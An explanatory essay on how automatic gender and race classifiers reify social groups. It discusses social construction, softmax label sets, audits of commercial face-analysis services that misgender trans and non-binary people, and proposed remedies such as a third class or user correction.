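# How classification systems reify gender and race

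## What it means to reify a social group

To reify a social group is to treat it as natural, fixed or objective even though people drew its boundaries and still dispute them. Scholars who study computing have argued that software that sorts people by gender or race does this. Such software takes a photograph, video or voice recording and returns a label such as "woman" or "Asian". It needs a list of labels in advance, and its results make sense only if a person's appearance or voice shows which label fits.

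The charge of reification concerns the list of groups these programs use and the idea that a face can reveal who belongs to them. Better accuracy would not answer this charge, though it would answer the more familiar complaint that the programs make more mistakes about some people than about others. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines the charge for image tagging, which attaches descriptive words to pictures so that people can search a photo collection or a blind reader can learn what a picture contains. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of research on speech software, extends the criticism to programs that infer a speaker's traits or alter an accent, arguing that they treat the link between voice and social identity as a fixed natural fact.

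### Social construction and essentialism

Philosophers call a category a social construction if it exists, or has the boundaries it has, because of human practices rather than nature alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of construction. In causal construction, social activity causes a thing to exist or persist, or controls its typical properties. Watchmakers cause watches to exist, for example, but a watch that had somehow always lain on a heath would still be a watch. In constitutive construction, social activity is part of what it is to be that thing. For example, a gathering is not a cocktail party unless someone recognises it as one.

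Gender theorists have used both ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender* describes one view that parents, peers and schools teach girls and boys different traits, which is causal construction. The legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon held that to be a woman is to occupy the submissive position in a sexual hierarchy, which is constitutive construction. Feminist philosophers disagree about which practices construct gender and what that construction consists of.

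Constructionists disagree about race in a similar way. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes "thin" constructionists as holding that society gave certain features their racial meaning but that a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry. "Thick" constructionists add social position, including the conditions of work and housing that go with a certain appearance or ancestry. The difference matters for software that uses photographs, because a photograph captures only part of what determines a person's race on the thin view and much less of it on the thick view.

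US senators exist only because of human conventions, and nobody mistakes the office for a natural kind. Gender and race may be *covertly* constructed, meaning that people mistake the product of a social practice for a fact of nature. A category can be reified only if its construction is covert in this sense, or if people know it is constructed but still treat it as natural.

A social group can be constructed and still be real. In the philosophy of race, constructionists hold this view against those who think races are biological kinds and sceptics who think there are no races at all. The one-drop rule in the United States, under which anyone with a known Black ancestor counted as Black, shows that a boundary people invented can have large effects. The philosopher Charles Mills argued that the rule was meant to keep the descendants of mixed unions subordinate. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology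 in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) also hold that people made race, that they could have made it differently, and that it still has power.

Hanna and colleagues also describe how unsettled racial categories are in practice. The best-known dispute in the study of fair algorithms concerned COMPAS, a program that scored criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The records in the dispute came from Broward County, Florida, which classified defendants as Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. But the US census treats "Hispanic" as an ethnicity and has a category for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. The journalists who began the dispute did not know how the county had determined defendants' race. The sociologist Pamela Oliver told Hanna and colleagues that the race recorded for one person can vary even within a single jurisdiction.

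Essentialism is the belief that the members of a group share an inner, unchanging nature that makes them what they are. Gold is the standard comparison, because its atomic structure explains its colour and weight. People reason about animals this way from an early age. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman told preschool children about a kangaroo adopted by goats. The children consistently expected it to be a good hopper rather than a good climber. People who essentialise a category also tend to think it has sharp boundaries.

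Haslam, Rothschild and Ernst (2000), in *Essentialist beliefs about social categories*, collected ratings of forty social categories on nine elements of essentialism and found two independent dimensions. The first was the degree to which people see a category as a natural kind. The second, which the psychologists named "entitativity" or "reification", was the degree to which people see it as a coherent entity with an inner core. This use of "reification" is narrower than the one in criticism of software, and findings about it do not automatically apply to the broader use.

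Essentialism is a belief, whereas reification is something people do. They often occur together, but one can occur without the other. A clerk may think the racial categories on a form are arbitrary and still put every applicant into one of them. An office full of such clerks will treat the categories as objective even though none of the clerks is an essentialist.

### Sex, gender identity, gender expression and perceived gender

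Everyday English uses "sex" and "gender" interchangeably, and so do many surveys and databases. The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), an expert panel's study for the US National Institutes of Health, separates the terms. It defines sex by a set of bodily traits: genitalia, secondary sex characteristics, gonads, chromosomes and hormones. Medical staff usually assign sex at birth from the genitalia alone. An estimated 1.7 per cent of people have an intersex trait, meaning that their sex traits do not all correspond to a single sex.

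The panel defines gender as linking gender identity, gender expression, and the expectations that a culture attaches to sex traits. Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender. Gender expression is how a person signals gender through behaviour and appearance, such as clothes and hair. A transgender person's gender identity differs from the sex they were assigned at birth, while a cisgender person's corresponds to it. "Non-binary" covers identities other than man and woman.

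Software adds perceived gender, the gender an observer assigns from appearance, to recorded sex, gender identity and gender expression. *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results* gives the example of a baby in pink clothes. Most people suppose that the baby is a girl, but the baby has no say in this and may be a boy. In adults, all four can differ. A doctor may have recorded someone as male at birth, while she knows herself to be a woman, wears a suit and short hair to work, and is taken for a man by strangers. A photograph of her shows her gender expression and some of her bodily features, but not her identity or the sex on her birth certificate.

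A similar distinction applies to race. According to Hanna and colleagues, police records of people's race may come from what they said about themselves, from other state records, or from an officer's visual impression of them.

Some people reject this vocabulary, and the opposing view became US federal policy in January 2025 through President Donald Trump's executive order, *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism* in the Federal Register (2025). The order recognizes two unchangeable sexes and defines a person as female or male by whether they belong, at conception, to the sex that produces the large or the small reproductive cell. It rejects gender identity as a basis for identification and requires agencies to list only "male" and "female" on forms that ask for sex. Someone who accepts these definitions will deny that people made the boundary, but still has no special reason to trust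 a gender classifier, since a photograph of a face gives at most indirect signs of reproductive biology.

### How a classifier assigns a label

Developers generally build gender and race classifiers with supervised learning, which adjusts a program until it reproduces labels that people have supplied. They first decide on a label set, the closed list of labels the program can assign, then gather images and attach one label to each. The labels may come from annotators who look at the pictures (perceived labels) or from the people in the pictures (self-identified labels). Either way, they become the ground truth, the standard for all later scoring.

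During training the program turns each image into one number for each label in the list. Call these numbers *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, where *k* is the number of labels. A common formula, the softmax function, converts them into scores between 0 and 1:

score for label *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / [exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)]

Suppose the list is "woman, man" and the program computes the numbers 2.0 and 0.5 for an image. The scores are then about 0.82 and 0.18. If the ground truth is "woman", the penalty is −ln(0.82), or about 0.20; if it is "man", the penalty is −ln(0.18), or about 1.70. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the program's internal settings to lower the average penalty over all the images. On a new image, the program returns the label with the highest score.

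The scores always add up to 1 across the list, so the program cannot assign any part of its score to a category outside it. A score of 0.5 for both "woman" and "man" means that the image gives no reason to prefer either label, not that the person is partly a woman and partly a man, or neither.

Developers measure a classifier's accuracy on images that they kept out of training. Suppose the ground truth marks 500 people as women and 500 as men, and the classifier matches it for 480 of the women and 490 of the men. Its accuracy is 97 per cent. Its true positive rate, the share of a category's members whom it labels as members, is 96 per cent for women and 98 per cent for men. All these figures measure agreement with the ground truth, so any errors in it also affect them. Suppose now that 20 of the 1,000 people are non-binary. If annotators marked each of them as a man or a woman, a two-label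 classifier can score 100 per cent while mislabelling all 20. If the ground truth records what people say about themselves, the same classifier must get all 20 wrong and cannot exceed 98 per cent.

Image taggers, by contrast, often score each word in their vocabulary separately and apply only the words whose scores pass a threshold. A tagger can therefore label a picture "person, street, umbrella" without mentioning gender, or apply both "man" and "woman" to the same picture. Somebody still has to fix the vocabulary beforehand, but requiring a system to assign everyone exactly one gender is a design choice.

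### The beliefs that reification strengthens

Katzman and colleagues start from the claim that social groups are human constructions whose boundaries are always contested and changing. People nonetheless often treat such groups as "natural, fixed, or objective", a formulation that draws on Hanna and colleagues, and this treatment reinforces certain beliefs. Image taggers are especially likely to do so, Katzman and colleagues argue, because they work from visual characteristics and apply tags from a list made in advance. Their definition contains four beliefs, which are worth separating:

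- The group is *salient*: whether someone belongs to it is worth noticing and recording.
- Membership is *immutable*: a person cannot move in or out, and the group itself does not change.
- The *borders are sharp*: everyone is clearly inside or clearly outside.
- Membership is *visible*: appearance shows who belongs.

Their main example, the binary gender classifier, depends on the belief in visibility and on the belief that there are only two gender identities.

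A classification system can support some of the four beliefs without supporting the others. The one-drop rule made race salient, permanent and sharply bounded, yet it classified by ancestry, so a person who looked white could count as Black. Law and custom thus reified race without relying on appearance to determine it. The executive order of 2025 treats sex the same way. A face classifier relies chiefly on visibility, and it supports immutability only weakly or even undermines it. If the same person gets a different gender label after a haircut, a user might conclude that gender is rather easy to change. Software may therefore reify groups differently from the older legal rules, by giving more weight to appearance.

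Separating the beliefs also helps answer the objection that, under so broad a definition, every word for a group reifies it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of a website where users can't create an account until they pick "Male" or "Female", and they cite Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's argument that such design choices are political. The form makes gender salient and gives it sharp borders, but it doesn't imply that gender is visible in a person's appearance, and users choose for themselves. A program that assigns one of the same two labels based on a photograph does imply this, and it removes the choice. A form with a blank space for gender suggests only that gender is worth asking about. Reification is in this sense a matter of degree, and a critic can say which of the beliefs a given design supports.

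### Stereotyping, demeaning, erasure and self-identification

Reification is one of four types of representational harm in the account of Katzman and colleagues. A representational harm damages the standing of a social group through the way something depicts it, as opposed to the loss of a job, a loan or another resource. The other three types are these:

- *Stereotyping* spreads over-generalised beliefs about a group. Some taggers apply "nurse" to pictures of female doctors, and some take female snowboarders for men.
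- *Demeaning* suggests that members of a group deserve less respect. Google Photos once tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas". A tagger that calls a religious group's wedding clothes a "costume" also demeans the group, more mildly.
- *Erasure* is a failure to recognise a group or the things bound up with its identity. A tagger erases Muslims if it does not apply "person" to people in hijabs.

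Katzman and colleagues treat denying people the ability to self-identify separately from these four harms. A system does this when it places people in social groups without their awareness, involvement or consent. They class it as a harm to individuals because it affects the person who receives the label, whereas a representational harm affects every member of a group, including those who never appear in a picture. If a system imposes labels on many people, however, the pattern can also reify, stereotype, demean or erase the groups.

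These distinctions are harder to apply in a few cases. One is an imaginary gender classifier that agrees with the self-description of every person whose photograph it processes. It misgenders nobody, and if all of these people use one of its labels, it erases nobody either. Katzman and colleagues nevertheless list apparently perfect gender tagging as a sign of reification, because they hold that real perfection is impossible. Suspicion is sensible for an actual product, since a perfect score probably means that the test left out the people on whom the classifier would fail, or that its ground truth was perceived gender. But their argument begs the question about the imaginary classifier by assuming that it cannot exist. That classifier would still harm individuals by labelling them without asking, even though every label is right. It would also give the strongest possible support to the belief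 that gender is visible, and that belief would be true as a generalisation about these people. The mistake would be an observer's further inference from "appearance tracks gender among these people at present" to "appearance reveals a natural kind", which no output of the classifier contains.

The tagger that calls a female doctor a nurse clearly stereotypes her, even though gender doesn't appear in its output and its vocabulary may contain no gender terms. Katzman and colleagues attribute the error to a link between gender and occupation in the program's internal representation of images. In their view, an internal notion of gender can itself be evidence of reification. Someone who thinks the harm lies in what people come to believe will find this harder to accept, because the user sees only the word "nurse". It is safer to say that the tagger stereotypes women and reifies gender at most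 indirectly.

Changing the label set can also lessen one harm while leaving another in place. For example, adding "non-binary" to a two-label gender classifier reduces the erasure of non-binary people. But the classifier must use some visual pattern to assign the new label, which implies that non-binary people look a certain way.

Later taxonomies differ on where reification belongs. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani et al., 2022) keeps it as a separate type and extends it beyond image tagging. In that paper, a system reifies "essentialist social categories" if it classifies people by narrow, socially constructed criteria and so reinforces the idea that human differences are inherent and static.

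*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) removes reification from the list of types of representational harm. It draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's analysis of speech acts. If someone at dinner asks "Can you pass the salt?", the illocutionary act is a request. Its illocutionary effect is what the act entails as a matter of language, namely that the hearer now has a request to respond to. Its perlocutionary effects are what happens in the world as a result, such as the hearer passing the salt. Corvi and colleagues analyse the outputs of language systems in the same way and reserve the word "harm" for perlocutionary effects, above all the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy.

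In one account, the reification of a social group is an illocutionary effect of three kinds of act. A stereotyping act presents a group's members as alike and as different from others, and makes some characteristic a test of who truly belongs. A demeaning act disempowers a group by marking it as different, without such a test. An erasing act presents a social hierarchy as simpler or more uniform than it is.

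Separating what a system does from what follows from it clears up a confusion, but it has a drawback. Suppose a tagger correctly applies "woman" to a picture of a woman. The tag doesn't insult anyone, deny a group's existence, or name a characteristic as the test of womanhood. If it is none of the three acts, it reifies nothing under this scheme, whereas Katzman and colleagues would count it as part of a practice that does reify. Corvi and colleagues also allow that an utterance may bring a social hierarchy to mind without entrenching it, as a question about popular meeting places for a gay community does. A defender of their view could reply that a list with only two genders is an erasing act because it oversimplifies gender. But the list is a property of the whole system, and no single tag reveals it. Corvi and colleagues analyze particular outputs, and they acknowledge that they set aside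 approaches based on distributions or performance. The definition of Katzman and colleagues fits classifiers better, because a classifier's reifying features are mostly in its label set and the type of input it uses.

The two groups also disagree about self-identification. Katzman and colleagues hold that denying people self-identification can lead to the four representational harms. Corvi and colleagues regard this denial as an effect of any act that characterises a person as a member of a group, not as a cause of stereotyping, demeaning or erasing acts. Part of the dispute disappears once it is clear whether a claim concerns one output or many. The effect of one output cannot cause that same output, but thousands of imposed labels can change what people expect of a group, and those expectations can shape the next system.

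### The argument against classifiers

The charge of reification amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. People made the boundaries of gender and race groups, and they dispute them.
2. Classifiers treat these groups as given, mutually exclusive and visible.
3. The outputs of classifiers lead people and institutions to believe this or to act on it.
4. The belief or the action does harm.

If all four premises are true, classifiers harm people by reifying gender and race. The first two alone establish only that classifiers rely on false assumptions about the groups they sort people into.

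Premise 1 joins two claims that need separate support. Disagreement about a category does not prove that people constructed it. Astronomers have disputed what counts as a planet, although people did not make the bodies in question, and hardly anyone disputes the rules of chess, which people did make. For race, the further support is that the alternatives to construction fail. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) cites the claim that geography, bodily features and genealogy, the natural candidates for a basis of race, all fail by the standard of scientific findings. For gender, much depends on what the word means. A defender of the executive order's definitions will say that "woman" names a sex and that its boundary is biological. The premise is much easier to defend for gender identity and expression, or for the social meaning of sex, than for the difference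 between two kinds of reproductive cell.

Premise 2 concerns design and is the easiest to check. A program with a closed list takes its groups as given, and the softmax function makes them mutually exclusive. A program that uses photographs as its input treats the groups as visible. Some taggers don't make the groups exclusive, because they score each tag separately. Developers can also deny that they hold any of these views. A company that says its product estimates perceived gender claims less than one that says its product detects gender, although customers may ignore the difference.

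Premise 3 is a causal claim about people, so inspecting software cannot settle it. The harm it describes could happen in two ways. In the first, users see labels and come to think of the groups as more natural than they did before. In the second, institutions act on the labels, whether or not anybody's beliefs change. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, rely on the second, arguing that systems that distribute resources unequally between racial groups give the categories consequences that keep them in place. This would happen even if every official in the system believed that race is socially constructed.

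Some critics would say premise 3 needs no experiment. Corvi and colleagues hold that an output entrenches a hierarchy as soon as a system produces it, simply by reproducing a representation of the world that involves that hierarchy. If entrenchment in this sense is already the harm, premises 3 and 4 become true largely by definition. But then a regulator or a company deciding on a product could infer little from the word "harm" about whether anyone is worse off, which is what they would want to know.

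For beliefs about race, the psychology is more specific than Premise 4 suggests. In *When the Minority Thinks "Essentially" Like the Majority*, Gill and Mendes (2016) separate two essentialist beliefs. One is that a group's members inherit a shared kind of body, and the other is that they also inherit a shared character and way of behaving. The 248 African Americans they surveyed about White people distinguished the two beliefs and endorsed the one about bodies more strongly, but only the belief about behaviour predicted negative attitudes. An earlier study by Andreychik and Gill had found the same pattern in White people's views of Black people.

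A program that classifies people's race from their faces most directly supports the belief about bodies, which did not predict prejudice in either study. These are correlations, and a belief about bodies might in time lead to a belief about behaviour, but the argument needs evidence for that link. Without it, the argument must rest on harms other than prejudice. Katzman and colleagues point out that a tag can make members of a group more visible and so more exposed to surveillance, violence or the loss of a job. The National Academies panel warns that a patient whom a clinic puts in the wrong category may not receive appropriate care, and that people whose documents do not match the gender they report can face harassment and limits on travel or voting. These harms can occur when an institution acts on the label, even if nobody believes that gender or race is natural.

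## Binary gender classification and its assumptions

Premise 2 of the argument is that classifiers treat social groups as given, mutually exclusive and visible. Researchers have tested this for gender by reading developers' descriptions of their methods and by submitting photographs to commercial products, and the results support the premise. There is weaker support for the further claim that classifiers treat gender as unchangeable.

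### What research papers assume

*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examines research on gender classifiers, known as automatic gender recognition. Keyes searched the archives of seven leading pattern recognition journals and conferences and found 58 relevant papers on face images, published between 1995 and 2017. Based on the study's percentages, 28 of them aimed to improve gender recognition, while the other 30 used it only to test a more general method.

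Keyes checked each paper for three assumptions that sociologists attribute to the traditional Western view of gender. According to this view, gender is binary (there are exactly two genders), immutable (nobody can move from one to the other), and physiological (outward bodily features determine it).

| Assumption | All 58 papers | 28 papers focused on gender | 30 other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 94.8% | 92.9% | 96.7% |
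| Immutable | 72.4% | 71.4% | 73.3% |
| Physiological | 60.3% | 82.1% | 40% |

Engineers rarely state a theory of gender, so Keyes inferred one from their papers. Keyes classified a paper as binary if it called gender classification a two-category problem, or if it described its labels as male and female without noting that anything was missing. A paper counted as physiological if it named bodily features as the way to tell men from women, for instance by reporting which parts of the face most affected the program's output.

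Keyes had to rely more on interpretation to judge whether papers treated gender as immutable. In one paper, researchers discussing a picture that their program had labelled female wrote, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" Keyes took this to show that the researchers had not considered that the person might be trans. Another paper listed gender with age and race as "biological traits", which Keyes read as traits that a person cannot change.

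Papers that don't discuss their assumptions about gender affect the three figures differently. A paper that used two labels without further comment counts towards the 94.8 per cent. This describes the software fairly, since a two-label program treats gender as binary whatever its developers believe. But it probably overstates how many researchers believed gender was binary, because some must have known about non-binary people and used the labels that came with their data. For the other two assumptions, a paper that doesn't address the assumption is counted as not making it, which lowers the figures. Keyes attributes the lower figure for immutability to this lack of discussion and found no acceptance that gender can change. The effect is clearest for the physiological assumption, which was recorded in 82.1 per cent of papers with a reason to discuss gender and 40 per cent of the rest.

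The finding on immutability is still the weakest of the three. The person in the picture may really have been a man in a wig, and someone who accepts that people change gender could have made the same joke. Listing gender as a biological trait doesn't necessarily imply that it is fixed, since the list also included age, which changes, though not by choice. Keyes coded the papers alone and reports no check by a second reader, which makes the interpretation of the joke less reliable but hardly affects the label counts.

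Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness through Feedback*, also hold that these systems treat gender as static, because each data item gets one label that cannot change over time. This is a fair description of a dataset, but a classifier can label the same person differently in the next photograph. The system treats gender as fixed only when somebody stores the result as a permanent fact about the person.

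Keyes also examined 12 papers, all from 2014 or later, in which human-computer interaction researchers used gender recognition. Nearly all studied social networks, and most relied on commercial software such as Face++ to infer users' gender from their profile pictures. None mentioned trans people or described how the tool defined gender. One group noted that the tool's racial categories were "limited to" three, but did not describe "male or female" that way.

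Some of these researchers did test their tools. One group reported an average confidence of 95.22 per cent in the software's gender labels, but a confidence score compares only the labels on the list, so it cannot show that one is missing. Another group compared the software's labels with words Twitter users had chosen to describe themselves, such as "husband" or "mom". The software labelled 82 per cent of 2,433 self-described women as female and 86 per cent of 2,033 self-described men as male. Its label disagreed with the self-description of about one user in six, although some of the profile pictures may have shown somebody else. A third group justified using Face++ by citing an earlier study that had called the software reliable.

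### Why two scores force a choice

With only two labels, the softmax formula reduces to a comparison. Let *z*F and *z*M be the numbers that the program computes for "female" and "male". Then:

score for female = exp(*z*F) / [exp(*z*F) + exp(*z*M)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*z*F − *z*M))]

score for male = 1 − score for female

The scores depend only on the difference between the two numbers. The score for "female" is about 0.88 whether the numbers are 3 and 1 or −4 and −6, even though the program found signs of both categories in the first case and little sign of either in the second. The higher score is never below 0.5, so the program always assigns a label.

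*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) found this pattern in commercial products. Kairos, a US service, scored one picture 0.00001 for female and 0.99999 for male. Clarifai, another US company, scored a picture of a young woman beside a statue 0.500002 for one gender and 0.49997 for the other, and the higher score determined the label. In every service that reported a score, the assigned gender scored at least 0.5.

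In their most striking example, IBM's service returned "female" with a score of 0.9998667 for an Instagram post tagged #agender, a word for people who have no gender. (The photograph printed with the example is a stock picture, to protect the user's privacy.) If the service used the formula above, the number for "female" exceeded the number for "male" by about 8.9. The score means the picture was much more like the training pictures labelled female than like those labelled male. It doesn't measure whether either word applies to the person, because the program could return only "female" or "male".

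The same companies' image taggers did not force this choice, because they appeared to score each word separately, with a calculation such as 1 / [1 + exp(−*z*)]. For the woman beside the statue, Clarifai's tagger returned "boy" at 0.91 and "girl" at 0.904, and also returned "child" and "adult". For one picture, Amazon's gender classifier gave a score of 0.992 for female, while its tagger gave the word "female" only 0.612. The taggers' gender labels still followed the binary, as Scheuerman and colleagues saw labels for men, women, boys and girls, but none for trans men.

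### An audit of commercial services

Scheuerman and colleagues reviewed several dozen services and examined ten in detail. According to their table, eight of the ten classified gender, always as one of two values. Seven used "male" and "female" or their initials, while Clarifai used "masculine" and "feminine" under the heading "gender appearance". Google Cloud Vision and the Bulgarian service Imagga had no gender classifier. The large US companies left race and ethnicity out of their products, so they evidently did not consider every demographic label necessary.

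To test accuracy, the team asked seven queer, trans or non-binary acquaintances which words people use for their own gender. They received 24 and chose seven that were common as Instagram hashtags and had few other meanings. For each hashtag they collected 350 public pictures, 2,450 in all, keeping only clear, unfiltered pictures of a single face. They then ran the pictures through four gender classifiers. "Female" counted as correct for #woman and #transwoman, and "male" for #man and #transman, with Clarifai's "feminine" and "masculine" treated as equivalents. These were the true positive rates:

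| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman | #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% | 0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 100.0% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% | 0% |
| Mean | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% | 0% |

The team entered zero in the last column without needing to check the results, because no service had a label that could be correct for these 1,050 pictures.

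The paper's text names Microsoft as the most accurate service on #transman, but the table's figures show that Clarifai was. The table also lists only 100 pictures for Microsoft under #woman instead of 350. If this is not a misprint, Microsoft's perfect score for #woman is based on fewer pictures; without that score, the mean for #woman is 97.7 per cent. Neither discrepancy affects the main result. A rate near 70 per cent from 350 pictures has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and the gap between #man and #transman averages 27 points.

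When a classifier with only two labels misclassifies a trans man, it labels him female, and when it misclassifies a trans woman, it labels her male. Amazon's classifier labeled 134 of the 350 trans men female. Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their programs on few trans people and on a narrower range of men than of women. Their guess is reasonable, but they had no access to the training data.

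The reliability of the figures also depends on the hashtags, which served as the ground truth. Because the person who posted the picture chose the tag, it is better evidence of gender identity than a stranger's impression, but it is still imperfect. Many posts carried several of the seven tags. Some trans men use #man, and some people who use #transwoman do not call themselves women. The team acknowledged these problems but had to ignore them to calculate the rates.

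People who tag pictures #transman may also differ from trans men in general. They may be documenting a transition, and so be at an earlier stage of it, and the tag excludes trans men who never mention the subject online. The true rate for all trans men could therefore be higher than 70.5 per cent. On the other hand, the team discarded blurred, filtered and partly hidden faces, which probably raised every rate in the table. It also did not examine skin tone, which the earlier audit *Gender Shades* had linked to gender errors. The study is better evidence that accuracy differs between these groups of Instagram users than of the services' accuracy for any population.

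Individual pictures show details that the rates leave out. In one, a bearded trans man held up a syringe, with a caption about being back on testosterone, and Microsoft's service labelled him female. In another, an agender person wore a T-shirt with the words "not cis". All four services misclassified this person, Amazon's as "female" and the other three as "male".

### What overall accuracy hides

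A hypothetical group of 10,000 people includes 60 trans men and women, 40 non-binary people and 9,900 cisgender people, with as many men as women. In this example, a classifier performs at the mean rates from the audit, with the #man and #woman rates standing in for those of cisgender people.

| Group | People | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cisgender women | 4,950 | 4,866 |
| Cisgender men | 4,950 | 4,831 |
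| Trans women | 30 | 26 |
| Trans men | 30 | 21 |
| Non-binary people | 40 | 0 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 9,744 |

The classifier's overall accuracy is 97.4 per cent. Its accuracy on cisgender people alone is 98.0 per cent, so including the other 100 people lowers accuracy by only about half a point. Yet the classifier mislabels 53 of those 100 people, compared with about 2 in every 100 cisgender people. Those 100 people make up one per cent of the group but account for about a fifth of the errors. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy has little reason to investigate, because correcting all 53 errors would improve it no more than correcting 53 of the 203 errors on cisgender people.

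Keyes argues that errors concentrated on one population amount to discrimination, even if every program makes mistakes and the population is small, particularly when other institutions already misclassify the same people. The example suggests another reason to take these errors seriously, which is that better training cannot correct all of them. It might correct the 13 errors on trans men and women, but it cannot correct the 40 errors on non-binary people while the list has only two labels.

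### Adding a third class

In *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images*, Wu, Protopapas and colleagues (2020) tried to remedy binary classification by adding a third label. They first trained a two-label classifier on Adience, a collection of photographs from Flickr, and it matched 94.37 per cent of the labels in a test on that collection. They then gathered 2,000 pictures of 67 people from a Wikipedia list of people with non-binary identities, merging those who called themselves non-binary, genderfluid, genderqueer or agender into one class. When they added such pictures to a more diverse test set, the two-label classifier's accuracy fell to 51.67 per cent, with 0 per cent on the new class. After they retrained with three labels, their best system reached 90.39 per cent overall and 91.97 per cent on non-binary people.

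The rise from 0 to 91.97 per cent is less impressive than it looks. Each of the 67 people appears in about 30 pictures, and the team do not say whether they kept each person's pictures together when they divided the images between training and testing. If the same people were in both sets, the program could have succeeded by recognising faces from training. The 67 are also public figures, and the three whose pictures introduce the collection are drag performers, who are not typical of non-binary people.

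The proportions in the test set matter too, because 510 of its 1,260 pictures, or 40 per cent, showed non-binary people, whereas only 40 of the 10,000 people in the hypothetical group are non-binary. A classifier with the reported rate would find about 37 of those 40. The best system also mislabelled about one in ten of the men and women. If half of those errors were the label "non-binary", about 498 of the 9,960 men and women would receive it, and only 7 per cent of all the people given that label would be non-binary. A third class can thus reduce the erasure of non-binary people while misgendering a larger number of men and women.

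Wu and colleagues accept that gender identity may not show in a person's appearance and that some people reject gender labels altogether. They propose replacing the classes with a scale from femininity to masculinity. A scale would describe gender expression in more detail, but it would still assign an agender person a position, probably near the middle. A score there would mean "some of each" or "no clear signs" rather than "no gender".

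Offering a third option does not ensure that a program will use it. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) reports a test in which InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text), was asked to label people in computer-generated pictures as female, male, nonbinary or unclear. The model labeled 332 of 5,675,715 people "nonbinary", or about one in 17,000. The people in the pictures do not exist, so these labels cannot be compared with how they identify themselves. The results show only that the model almost never linked an appearance to the word "nonbinary".

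Keyes makes the more basic objection that no system that defines people's gender without their consent can be trans-inclusive, and calls the idea "a contradiction in terms". Keyes argues that being trans shows that people's knowledge of their own gender takes priority over what others assign them, whereas the software exists to assign gender. This argument succeeds against any use in which the software's output is final, such as a door that opens only for people it classifies as women. It is less persuasive against a guess that the person can overrule, because estimating someone's gender does not define it, just as estimating their age does not define how old they are.

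Quaresmini and Zanotti design a system on this principle. It shows the user a predicted label and allows five seconds to replace it with "man", "woman" or "non-binary", and the user's answer is final. They trained it on data with only two labels, so at first it misclassifies every non-binary person until that person corrects it. If the user does nothing, the predicted label stands, so hesitating or looking away counts as agreement. They also ask why the system should guess at all when it could ask the user.

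A trans-inclusive system needs pictures of trans people, and collecting them can do harm. In 2013 Karl Ricanek, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina at Wilmington, announced the HRT (hormone replacement therapy) Transgender database. Kayser-Bril's *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online* reports that it held about 10,000 pictures of 38 people, taken from YouTube videos in which they documented their treatment. Vice's *Facial Recognition Researcher Left a Trans Database Exposed for Years* says it held over a million images. The researchers did not have explicit permission from the people who made the videos, and the full videos stayed in an unprotected online folder until 2021. Keyes and Austin, in *Feeling fixes*, investigated the database's history and called what they found "paradigmatic examples of algorithmic injustices".

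The database was meant to help software recognise the same person before and after hormone therapy, not to classify gender, although Keyes cites research on recognising faces across a gender transition as an attempt at trans-inclusive gender recognition. Such a project avoids the assumption of immutability because it accepts that a person's gendered appearance can change. It still exposes the people in the pictures, which suggests that correcting the assumptions would not remove every harm.

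### Labelling appearance instead of gender

Clarifai uses the heading "gender appearance" and so does not claim to detect gender itself, which means part of the criticism does not apply. Appearance is visible by definition, and a person can look feminine one day and masculine the next, so the label does not imply that identity is visible or permanent.

Taking the label literally also changes what counts as an error. Suppose a trans man with long hair and make-up is labelled "feminine". The audit counts this as a mistake because it compares the label with his hashtag, but the label may accurately describe how most observers would see the picture. On that reading, Clarifai's 76.0 per cent on #transman measures how often masculine appearance and male identity coincided in these pictures.

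The label set is still open to criticism. Looks can be masculine and feminine at once, or neither, but Clarifai's classifier had to assign one label, as its scores for the woman beside the statue show. What counts as masculine or feminine also depends on local conventions about hair, clothes and make-up, but the output presents it as a property of the image. Customers can also ignore the heading. Giggle, an Australian app for women only, used gender recognition to check who could join. Quaresmini and Zanotti recount that the software accepted Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, but a human reviewer later classed her as a man and the app blocked her. A company that buys a "feminine appearance" score to decide who can join will be treating it as a test of who is a woman.

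### Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Some vendors have withdrawn gender labels since 2019, so the audit describes older products. Quaresmini and Zanotti report that most gender recognition tools still return either "male" or "female", and that companies typically do not explain whether the labels refer to sex or gender identity.

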